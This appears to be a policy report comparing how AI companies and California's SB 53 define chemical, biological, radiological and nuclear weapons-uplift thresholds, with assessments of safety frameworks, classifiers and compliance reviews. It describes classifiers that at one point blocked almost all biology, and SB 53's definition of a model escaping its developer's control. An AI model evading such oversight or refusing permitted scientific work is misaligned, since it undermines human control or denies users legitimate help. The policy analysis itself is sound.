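| Anthropic, new weapons | Chemical, biological | A well-resourced team | Replacing scarce experts | The best AI models of 2023 | COVID-19 or worse |
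| OpenAI, "High" level | Chemical, biological | Novices with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful" help | Tools available in 2021 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Google DeepMind | All four | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift that adds to expected harm | No fixed date | "Severe", without a figure |
| Meta | Chemical, biological | Low-skilled actors up to experts | "Significant" uplift, or uniquely enabling an attack | Other available tools | "Catastrophic", without a figure |
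| Microsoft | All four | Any actor | "Significant" uplift | No answer | No figure |
| Amazon | All four | Non-experts | "Material" uplift, enough to make and use a weapon reliably | Public research and tools such as web search | No figure |
| xAI | Weapons of mass destruction | Malicious users of any skill | Measured by how many restricted questions the model answers | No answer | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion |
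| Cohere | No weapons threshold | – | – | – | – |

The companies give much the same answer to the sixth question, who measures it. They do so themselves, often with some outside testers. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision on each Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers of the company's models produced every three to six months. An outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Crossing a weapons threshold does not make a review compulsory. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, can also ask for a review. It did not ask for one for the August 2026 Risk Report, according to the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

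### Four kinds of weapon, or two

Amazon, Google DeepMind and Microsoft cover all four CBRN categories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta set thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, although Anthropic and OpenAI originally covered all four.

In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of "research categories", which it studies but for which it sets no threshold. OpenAI fully tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, and either sudden or irreversible, and if AI adds something new to it. Nuclear weapons may not meet the last condition, because the main obstacle to building them is obtaining fissile material rather than know-how.

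Anthropic dropped the same two categories in February 2026. Neither the policy nor its changelog gives a reason. On its Frontier Red Team page, Anthropic says it worries most about biology because a virus can spread far beyond the original target, and because progress elsewhere in biotechnology may have removed some of the material obstacles that used to protect the public. Those are good reasons to put biology first, but they don't explain why Anthropic kept chemical weapons in the policy and removed radiological ones, since the effects of both are mostly local.

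Cohere went further in February 2025 and declined to build its framework around such weapons. It argued that research on these dangers was immature and often lacked a clear account of how harm would occur. It also said that studies of biological risk covered access to information but not the other steps in an attack, and did not systematically compare language models with the internet. This was a reasonable criticism of much of the early research, but it is weaker now that developers have run trials comparing people with and without a model. Cohere's models have also generally been less capable than those of the largest laboratories, so it had less reason to expect its own products to pose these dangers.

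A company can name all four categories without testing for all four. Anthropic's 2025 policy had an upper threshold for "CBRN" weapons, but its working definition of that threshold mentioned only biologists and a bioweapons team.

### How Anthropic rewrote its thresholds

Anthropic has published every version of its policy since 2023, so it is possible to follow its definitions from one wording to the next.

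In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the lower threshold was a model's ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. According to an appendix, testers should compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources available in 2023. The imagined attackers had money and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start.

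This is one of the most complete definitions any developer has published, but its wording was inconsistent. The summary table referred to people who create or obtain "and deploy" a weapon, while the appendix referred to "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. A model that could help someone produce an agent but not spread it would cross the threshold under the appendix but perhaps not under the table. Anthropic also admitted in a footnote that the comparison with 2023 "is hard to make in practice".

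Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the whole earlier policy in February 2026. Its lower threshold covers "non-novel" weapons, meaning kinds that already exist. The threshold still applies to the same people and still uses the phrase "significantly help", but the weapon must now be chemical or biological and have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The new version drops the year of preparation and the comparison with 2023.

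The added condition about catastrophe narrows the definition, but how much is unclear. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A strict reading would exclude a nerve agent attack that killed five hundred people. Anthropic probably doesn't read it so strictly, because the threshold includes chemical weapons by name and hardly any known chemical weapon could destabilise the world.

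Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. In 2025, crossing the lower threshold required a defined set of safeguards, known as ASL-3. The thresholds are now part of the industry recommendations, and Anthropic lists its own plans next to each one. For known weapons, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones.

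None of this explains the new wording on weapons. Anthropic did say it was less specific in general because it can't yet describe in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It had already stopped specifying tests beforehand in October 2024, because a fixed test might miss a new danger or trigger a warning too early.

The threshold for more advanced weapons work changed more than the lower one, and changed twice.

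| | May 2025 | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | All four kinds | Chemical, biological | Chemical, biological |
| People | State programmes with moderate resources | "Threat actors", such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | A well-resourced team |
| Help | "Substantially uplift" | "Significantly help" | Replace one of a small number of leading specialists |
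| Comparison | The world in 2023, as a general aim | None | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Harm | None stated | "Far beyond" COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

### Scarce expertise and the world of 2023

Anthropic based its May 2026 wording, which is still in version 3.4, on the belief that the main barrier to inventing a new chemical or biological weapon is a shortage of people who know how. A model crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for these experts, so that a team could use it to do what would otherwise require recruiting a world-leading specialist.

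Footnotes make most of these terms more precise. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top international programmes. The "small number" of specialists might be in the hundreds. "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. The team must also be able to complete the whole task with the model, from design to use, so a model that replaced the designer but left the team unable to produce anything would stay below the threshold.

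Anthropic said it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". The new version is stricter in that harm on the scale of COVID-19 is now enough, whereas the February text required far more. It is also looser about what counts as uplift. Zvi calls the replacement of scarce experts a reasonable main scenario, but worries about considering only that one. The 2025 text had listed "substantially accelerating existing processes" as a form of uplift. If a team already employs one of the few hundred specialists, and a model lets it finish in six months instead of five years, the team has become much more dangerous, but the model arguably stays below the threshold because it has replaced nobody.

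Anthropic adopted the new wording on 26 May 2026, about two weeks before it released Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model so far. In the model's system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the new-weapons threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very close to the February wording about significant help for threat actors. Mythos 5 would not necessarily have crossed the old threshold, which also required damage far beyond COVID-19. Still, Anthropic should have explained the change in more than one sentence, because it rewrote the threshold shortly before a model came close to it.

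The fixed date improves on the February text because it prevents the "risk creep" of always comparing with the latest models. The best models of 2023 included GPT-4, so any help GPT-4 could already give doesn't count against a new model. OpenAI compares with the tools of 2021, before the first version of ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so more of a model's help counts as new.

Since February 2026, Anthropic has not stated a comparison for its threshold on known weapons. That threshold covers people with only a basic background, whose skills vary least from year to year and who are the easiest to recruit for a trial, so a dated comparison would be more useful there than anywhere else in the policy.

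### A hundred deaths or a pandemic

The companies' stated levels of harm differ widely. In its 2025 framework, xAI concentrated on requests that carried a real risk of more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI set its level at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons starts at harm on the scale of COVID-19, from which countries have reported about seven million deaths to the World Health Organization, some 70,000 times xAI's figure.

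These levels differ partly because the companies use them for different purposes. OpenAI uses its level to decide which kinds of risk its framework covers, and xAI uses its level to decide which requests should get the closest attention. Anthropic uses COVID-19 as a comparison only for the new weapons in its upper threshold, and its lower threshold covers smaller disasters.

Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in Tokyo killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, most of them not gravely. It is one of the worst chemical attacks by a non-state actor, but its death toll is below all three levels. A model that helped a group repeat it exactly might not count as a severe risk under any of these definitions. In practice a company would surely worry, because a group able to make sarin might make more of it the next time. But under these definitions, the company would class the risk as severe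 only if it considered the harm the attack could have caused rather than the harm it did cause.

Counting financial losses makes the levels harder to apply. A small release of a radioactive substance in a financial district might kill nobody but cost more than $1 billion in cleanup and lost business. That would exceed xAI's level but fall far short of OpenAI's.

### Ten percentage points

Suppose a company runs a trial in which novices attempt a harmless laboratory task that requires some of the same skills as weapons work. Half of them use the internet, and 20% of this group succeed. The other half also use a new AI model, and 30% succeed.

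The size of the trial matters first. If 10 of 50 people succeed without the model and 15 of 50 succeed with it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about minus 7 to plus 27 percentage points, so the model might have made no difference. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to between 5 and 15 points, and the model almost certainly helped. Statisticians would call the second result significant, meaning only that chance is an unlikely explanation, so a significant gain can still be too small to matter.

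Even if the trial was large and the gain is real, its apparent size depends on how the company describes it. A rise in the success rate from 20% to 30% can be described as a gain of ten percentage points, a 50% increase in success, or a fall in failure from 80% to 70%, which sounds modest. If a complete project requires five independent steps, each with these success rates, the chance of completing all five is about 0.03% without the model (0.2⁵) and about 0.24% with it (0.3⁵). Success is nearly eight times as likely with the model, but more than 99% of attempts would still fail.

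| Text | Wording | What someone must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code | "lower barriers to entry" | Whether the resulting risk is "unreasonable" |
| Seoul commitments | "intolerable" | Where the company's threshold lies |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | "meaningfully assist" | Whether one more success in ten is meaningful |
| Anthropic, known weapons | "significantly help" | Whether the gain is significant, and what the comparison group should have used |
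| OpenAI | "meaningful" help | The same, for a comparison group limited to the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Additional expected harm | How many people would try, and how much harm each success would do |
| Amazon | "Material" uplift, with reliable success | Whether a success rate of 30% is reliable |
| Microsoft | "Significant" uplift | Whether the gain is significant |

The trial has shown that the model lowers a barrier, but the Hiroshima code only asks developers to consider such effects. Amazon's wording comes closest to giving an answer. The model is probably below Amazon's threshold, because someone who fails seven times out of ten isn't reliable in any ordinary sense. That would still be true if the model had raised success from 1% to 30%, which most people would find much more alarming, because reliability depends mainly on the novice's final success rate and not on uplift,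 the amount by which the model raised it.

Google DeepMind's approach is the most logical, because expected harm depends on both the chance of success and the size of the disaster. It is also the hardest to use, because nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack. If ten people did and the trial predicted their success exactly, the model would add one successful attack, but the true number of attempts could be none or a thousand.

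The trial does not bear directly on Anthropic's new-weapons threshold, which concerns well-funded teams rather than novices. It also does not produce the figure xAI relied on in 2025, the share of restricted questions its models answered, which xAI aimed to keep below one in 20. That figure measures how well the safeguards work, so a very capable model and a harmless one could get the same score if both had the same good filter.

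A company could define its own threshold in one sentence, for example that a model crosses the threshold if it raises novices' success rate on a named task by more than ten percentage points over the tools available in 2023. Any such figure would be somewhat arbitrary, like the blood-alcohol limit for driving.

### The thresholds that current models have reached

In practice, companies have mostly acted as if a model had crossed a threshold without deciding whether it had. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off the early warning for its CBRN level.

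The position was similar in September 2026, when Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but looser safeguards, is available only to vetted users. In its *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Anthropic treats the model as having passed the known-weapons threshold, though it concedes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether any model has. It judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of the new-weapons threshold.

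The model scored high on the tests for known weapons. On two long virology tasks, it scored 0.81 and 0.87, where Anthropic had decided that anything above 0.80 would be notable. On a set of virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, while human experts had averaged 0.221. Yet Anthropic concludes only that the model's abilities "may cross" the threshold. These scores show that the model knows a great deal, but a written test can't measure how much further a novice would get with that knowledge.

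Anthropic relied heavily on people to assess the model's help with new weapons. Specialists in chemical and biological defence worked through disaster scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches, 2 meant the model saved an expert meaningful time, and 4 meant rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer. The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third chemist gave it 0. None of the experts has yet given any model a 4.

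This scale is the closest thing Anthropic has published to a measure of how much help is too much. A threshold defined as replacing a world-leading specialist would naturally correspond to a score of 4. Scores depend heavily on the judge, since the chemists' ratings of the same model ranged from 0 to the equivalent of a 3. The scale measures help relative to a textbook or a web search, whereas the policy's comparison is with the AI models of 2023. This makes the scale more cautious, because help that a 2023 model could already have given still earns points.

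One exercise seems to be evidence against this. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Some were plant disease specialists and others general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise.

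That sounds rather like a model standing in for scarce experts, but there are good reasons not to treat it as decisive. The task was defensive, the teams produced plans rather than working products, and only a few teams took part. Anthropic also found elsewhere that the model had few original ideas, gave overconfident estimates and made mistakes that usually only experts caught. Anthropic's conclusion is defensible, but it rests on weighing such findings against each other, not on any figure in the policy. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points out that the conclusion depends on labour-intensive tests with human participants.

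### From a definition to a filter

To enforce a definition in a policy, developers need a system that can quickly determine whether to answer a particular question. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those within their scope. For most users, this scope is the practical boundary between ordinary biology and weapons knowledge.

The range of blocked content is much wider than the definition. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes three kinds. The first is clearly harmful, and the second, which has both good and bad uses, includes much of virology, toxicology and molecular design. The third is a safety margin of questions that are very probably innocent but resemble the other two kinds. When Fable 5 came out, this margin was so wide that the classifiers blocked almost all biology.

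Anthropic chose broad filters knowing that they would frustrate legitimate users. It argues that the same work can help or harm people, in vaccine research and in other fields. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom. A skilled attacker can present a dangerous request as this kind of research. Anthropic says that without broad filters it would have had to delay the model by weeks or months.

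In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed what its classifier blocks, without changing its definition of a dangerous model. Staff rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, consulted experts and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85%. Questions about laboratory results or symptoms now usually get through, while professional drug development remains blocked.

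The system passes a blocked request to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, and the conversation continues. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic treats that model as past the known-weapons threshold too, so it needs its own protections. The arrangement mainly keeps users away from the stronger model's additional abilities, which matter most for new weapons.

Exemptions also change where the boundary falls. Anthropic already let some users work without the classifiers in 2025, and life scientists can now apply to a verification programme for access with looser restrictions. This is a sensible way to handle dual-use knowledge, because whether an answer is dangerous can't be judged from its content alone, and it is easier to check who is asking. But it makes vetting part of the definition, since whether an answer about a toxin counts as weapons knowledge then depends on who asked for it, much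 as a toxin's status under the weapons treaties depends on its purpose.

Anthropic's policy definitions, however well worded, also give no protection in conversations where the filters are off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a disclosure in the August 2026 Risk Report that the biological classifiers had not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months. The danger was presumably lower than it would have been with the public, because contractors are a smaller and better-known group.

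There may be another, unpublished definition between the policy and the filter. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for CBRN weapons. It kept a list of particular capabilities that would lead it to add stronger safeguards, but treated the list as sensitive and planned to share it with bodies such as government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Version 3.4 of the policy doesn't mention the list, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic still uses one.

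Anthropic has good reason to keep such a list private, since publishing it would show an attacker which pieces of knowledge are hardest to get and most worth seeking. But this means nobody outside the company can check the most precise part of the definition. Anthropic could partly address this without publishing any item on the list, by stating how many capabilities it contains, which kinds of weapon they concern, who has reviewed them and when it last changed them.

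## Have the companies kept their promises, and how precise are their thresholds?

At the latest full counts, twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a safety framework. Most of the twelve set some kind of threshold for weapons risks, but outside assessors generally find these thresholds too vaguely worded for anyone but the company to check.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

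METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracks the published frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six signatories have none, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu.ai). IBM has summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but METR counts neither among the twelve.

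The number of published frameworks has hardly changed since the February 2025 deadline. Homewood, Williams and colleagues counted twelve in May 2025 (*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, 2025), and Williams and Freund counted twelve in March 2026 (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) had not published one by June, and the institute was still urging Mistral AI to publish one.

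A company that doesn't build frontier models has less to put in a framework, which may explain some of the absences. That explanation is weak for Mistral AI and Z.ai, because both are among the nine leading AI companies the institute grades.

Some organisations have published a framework without signing anything at Seoul. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese non-profit, released one in July 2025 with the social enterprise Concordia AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes the framework's "yellow lines" as early warnings and its "red lines" as marking unacceptable risk. One of the red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". This wording is very close to the G7's and equally unclear about how far a model must lower the barriers.

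In Seoul, the companies promised to set thresholds and to hold back models whose risks they couldn't reduce enough, so publishing a framework alone doesn't keep the promise. In December 2025, METR recorded which of these elements each framework contained.

| What the company had published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds, with conditions for halting both development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
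| Capability thresholds, with conditions for halting deployment only | Amazon, xAI |
| Capability thresholds, with conditions for halting development only | Magic |
| A framework without capability thresholds | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Another kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

Only six of the twenty companies had published all three elements. The Seoul text allows thresholds that are not based on capabilities, so Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not necessarily break their promise by leaving out capability thresholds. All nine companies that had capability thresholds applied them to at least biological weapons.

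### A median score of 18%

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, has made the most detailed assessment of the twelve frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each one against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A company got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% for an exemplary answer. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores.

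Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Amazon and Microsoft 18% each, Nvidia and xAI 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. If the eight signatories without a framework counted as zeros, the median for all twenty would be 10.5%.

A company that copied the best answer to each criterion from the other frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal without inventing anything. This is easiest in governance, because banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors. Copying would bring a company to 75% in governance but only 39% in risk analysis, which includes thresholds. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods needed to do risk analysis well may not exist yet.

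All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining their risk tolerance, the most risk they are willing to accept. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. A full definition would combine a probability with an amount of harm, such as a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage, but none of the companies gave one. OpenAI states how many deaths it considers severe, but not what probability of them it would accept.

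Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their thresholds, and most relied on terms such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining what counts as meaningful. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet, such as keeping the success rate of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden answers below 1%.

Some wording became less precise as companies revised it. The weapons thresholds in Google DeepMind's previous framework referred to "dual-use scientific protocols" and a "self-replicating CBRN agent". In September 2025 the company replaced these terms with wording about uplift in "reference scenarios". Stelling and colleagues lowered Google DeepMind's score, though they accept that a company may have learned that its old wording was wrong. Without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the company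 corrected a mistake or weakened its commitment.

These percentages should be read with some caution because SaferAI scored companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. For example, xAI had promised to share evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The scores also don't measure whether a threshold is set at the right level, so a company could set its weapons threshold far too high and still score well if it described the threshold clearly.

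Scoring also involves judgement, even with detailed criteria and colleagues checking the results. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but another assessor, AI Lab Watch, used a broader range of evidence and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The benchmark comes from industries with decades of accidents to learn from, so low scores are partly to be expected in a young field. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this, but G42's result deserves less weight than the others.

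Anthropic's 34% is out of date, because it belongs to the policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

### Weapons tests and the White House commitments

There is less evidence on what companies actually do. The most systematic study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, covers the White House commitments, which nine more companies joined after July 2023. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and applies them to 16 companies, ten of which also signed the Seoul commitments. It counts only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the four researchers each scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the results, and the whole team settled the rest.

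The average company passed 53% of the tests. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the test most relevant to weapons, which was whether a company's red-teaming covered all the promised risks. The test combined weapons risks with the four other red-teaming topics in the commitments, and a company that missed any one topic failed the whole test. Amazon failed because the researchers found no sign that it had tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use, although they credited it under another heading with reporting its evaluations of CBRN threats. We therefore can't tell from this result how many of the other 14 companies had neglected weapons.

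A company could also fail by not disclosing what it had done. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company that tested thoroughly for weapons risks but published nothing would look the same as one that never tested. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what evidence is enough to show that a company has kept them. The companies that made the Seoul commitments had already promised more openness than these eight required, but nobody specified what evidence would be enough there either.

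### A number that stops nothing

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, looks at both companies' documents and their conduct. For its summer 2026 index, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies using evidence up to 3 June. In the safety framework category, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba had published no framework but each got a D-, largely because of the Chinese rules they work under.

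These grades cover all severe risks, not only CBRN, but the recommendations apply to CBRN thresholds too. The institute advises Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and advises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable.

xAI already had a number, its target of answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. It measured this with its own set of biology and chemistry questions, which it had developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. However, as the Future of Life Institute found in a comparison of frameworks from late 2025, xAI had not connected the figure to any particular attack or safeguard. The 2026 index found that xAI still had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding". Anyone with access to xAI's results could check whether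 a model had met the target, but a model that missed it could still go on sale. A vaguer threshold that sometimes delayed a release would probably protect the public better.

The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, so it is not a neutral observer. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, though this doesn't count towards the grade for safety frameworks. Panel members also weigh the evidence as they see fit, so small differences between grades mean little.

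### Anthropic's policy and the promise not to deploy

The index's panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a red line. Anthropic's change is the easiest to examine because the company explained it at length.

When Anthropic made the Seoul commitments in May 2024, it was still using the first version of its policy, in which it promised to pause if a model was about to reach the next level of capability before the required safeguards were ready. As Williams and Freund recount, the only exception that depended on competitors was for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to October 2024, Anthropic widened this exception to let it lower its safeguards if another developer passed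 one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause and turned many of the stronger safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not commit to following alone.

Besides citing the pressure of competition, Anthropic argued that the old policy had given it a bad incentive. If crossing a threshold means expensive safeguards or a pause, a company has a strong reason to conclude that its model hasn't crossed it. Any threshold that a company applies to itself has this problem, and vague wording makes it worse.

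The new policy arguably still fits the Seoul text. Signatories may change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons, as Anthropic did, and they choose their own thresholds. Anthropic still promises, whatever its rivals do, to keep at least its current protections on models that pass its chemical and biological thresholds. If it regards the risk as intolerable only when those protections are missing, it can keep the Seoul promise by never releasing such a model without them.

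However, Williams and Freund say it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it couldn't meet this remaining commitment. A more serious problem is that Anthropic may conclude in a Risk Report that the danger from AI across the industry is unacceptably high, and still go ahead because its own model adds little to it.

Nothing public shows that Anthropic has broken the Seoul promise, but its 2026 policy no longer rules out doing so. For example, a future Claude model might be able to replace the rare experts needed to design a new pathogen, while the existing filters let too many dangerous answers through. If a rival had already released a similar model with weaker filters, Anthropic could argue under its policy that its own model would make the world only slightly more dangerous, and release it with the approval of its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Seoul promise has no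 exception for what rivals do. Anthropic could rely on the rival's model only if it had defined its threshold beforehand as an amount of added risk, which the Seoul footnote allows, but its published weapons thresholds describe capabilities instead.

Williams and Freund don't discuss Seoul. They disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. Anthropic could have kept the old promise and paused, or kept it and used the exception whenever a pause became inconvenient. Williams and Freund think it was better to drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting, and they think Anthropic's own argument obliges it to push harder for regulation. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change, and its reviewers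 argue that such "moving goalpost" behaviour has damaged safety frameworks in general.

The argument from honesty is fairly convincing for a policy that Anthropic wrote alone. It is weaker for the Seoul commitments, because many companies made the same promise, partly so that no company would have to be careful by itself. Anthropic has some reason to doubt the others, because eight of them haven't published a framework. But if it now thinks the promise not to deploy depends on what rivals do, it should say so about the Seoul commitments as well as its own policy.

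Other companies raise the same question with less explanation. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind's 2025 framework allows the company to justify releasing a model because it adds little risk beyond what competitors already offer. Meta's threshold for stopping development applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack. If Meta and another company finished equally dangerous models in the same week, neither model would uniquely enable an attack, so Meta's rule might not stop development of its model.

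### What an outside reviewer could find out

Scoring a framework can't show whether the company follows it. In a third-party compliance review, an independent organisation examines whether a company keeps the promises in its framework. Homewood and colleagues suggest that an accounting firm could do this with specialists in testing AI models. The reviewers might read internal reports as well as published documents, interview staff and inspect monitoring systems.

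With that access, a reviewer could check whether the company ran weapons tests when it had promised to, whether the right people saw the results before a release, and whether the promised safeguards were running. Someone who inspected Anthropic's monitoring systems might have noticed that its biological filters had failed to cover contractors for eleven months, which a person scoring the company's policy from outside could not have known. Homewood and colleagues add that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't raised with senior managers.

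G42 and Anthropic have both promised reviews of this kind, roughly once a year. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic limited its reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had followed its procedure for deciding whether a model would "significantly help" a novice, but would not judge whether the decision was right. A company with a weak weapons threshold could therefore pass a compliance review every year. Homewood and colleagues likewise distinguish compliance from adequacy, which is whether the framework and its safeguards are good enough to control the risk.

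Outside reviews could still make thresholds more precise. A reviewer can either apply a framework as written or first turn it into a list of specific controls and check each one. To turn a weapons threshold into a specific control, the company and the reviewer would have to agree on which test results count as significant help. The public might never see the agreed standard, but the reviewer would know it and could object if the company changed it just before a release. In the more ambitious reviews that Homewood and colleagues describe, the company also delays certain steps until it complies in key areas.

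The main objection is security. Reviewers would learn how a company protects its models, and for weapons risks they might also see test questions or a private list of dangerous capabilities. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce this danger by vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Reviews also require money and staff time, which would be hardest on small developers.

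Publishing the results of regular reviews would help competitors as well as the public. Several companies set their safeguards partly by what their rivals do, but they have little reliable information about those rivals beyond what the rivals choose to publish. The reviews would give them some evidence of whether other developers keep their promises.

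## Have later laws fixed a definition or adopted the companies' own?

Nobody can fine a company for breaking the Seoul commitments or for writing a vague threshold. Since 2025, California, New York and the European Union have made rules for developers of the most capable models. Lawmakers can define the danger themselves, or they can let each company define it and penalise the company for breaking its own rules. California's statute partly does each. It sets how large a disaster must be, but leaves each company to decide which model capabilities could lead to one.

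### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the act covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning developers of such models with annual revenues above $500 million.

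The legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, escaping the control of its developer or user, or providing "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon.

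| Question | Answer in SB 53 | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which weapons? | All four kinds | Which agents and materials |
| In whose hands? | Anyone's, except in lawful activity of the federal government | The user's level of skill |
| How much help? | "Expert-level assistance" | What counts as expert-level |
| Compared with what? | Information that is public in a similar form | Public as of what date |
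| How much harm? | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | How likely the harm must be |
| Who measures it? | The developer | How far outsiders take part |

Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in Tokyo fell below the levels of harm that xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic chose. It would probably count as a catastrophe under California's statute, which counts serious injuries together with deaths. Falls in share prices don't count as property damage, so a scare that cut a company's market value by $5 billion would not qualify.

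SB 53 gives no figure for probability. The word "foreseeable" excludes far-fetched dangers, but it isn't clear whether a one in 10,000 chance of such an attack each year is "material".

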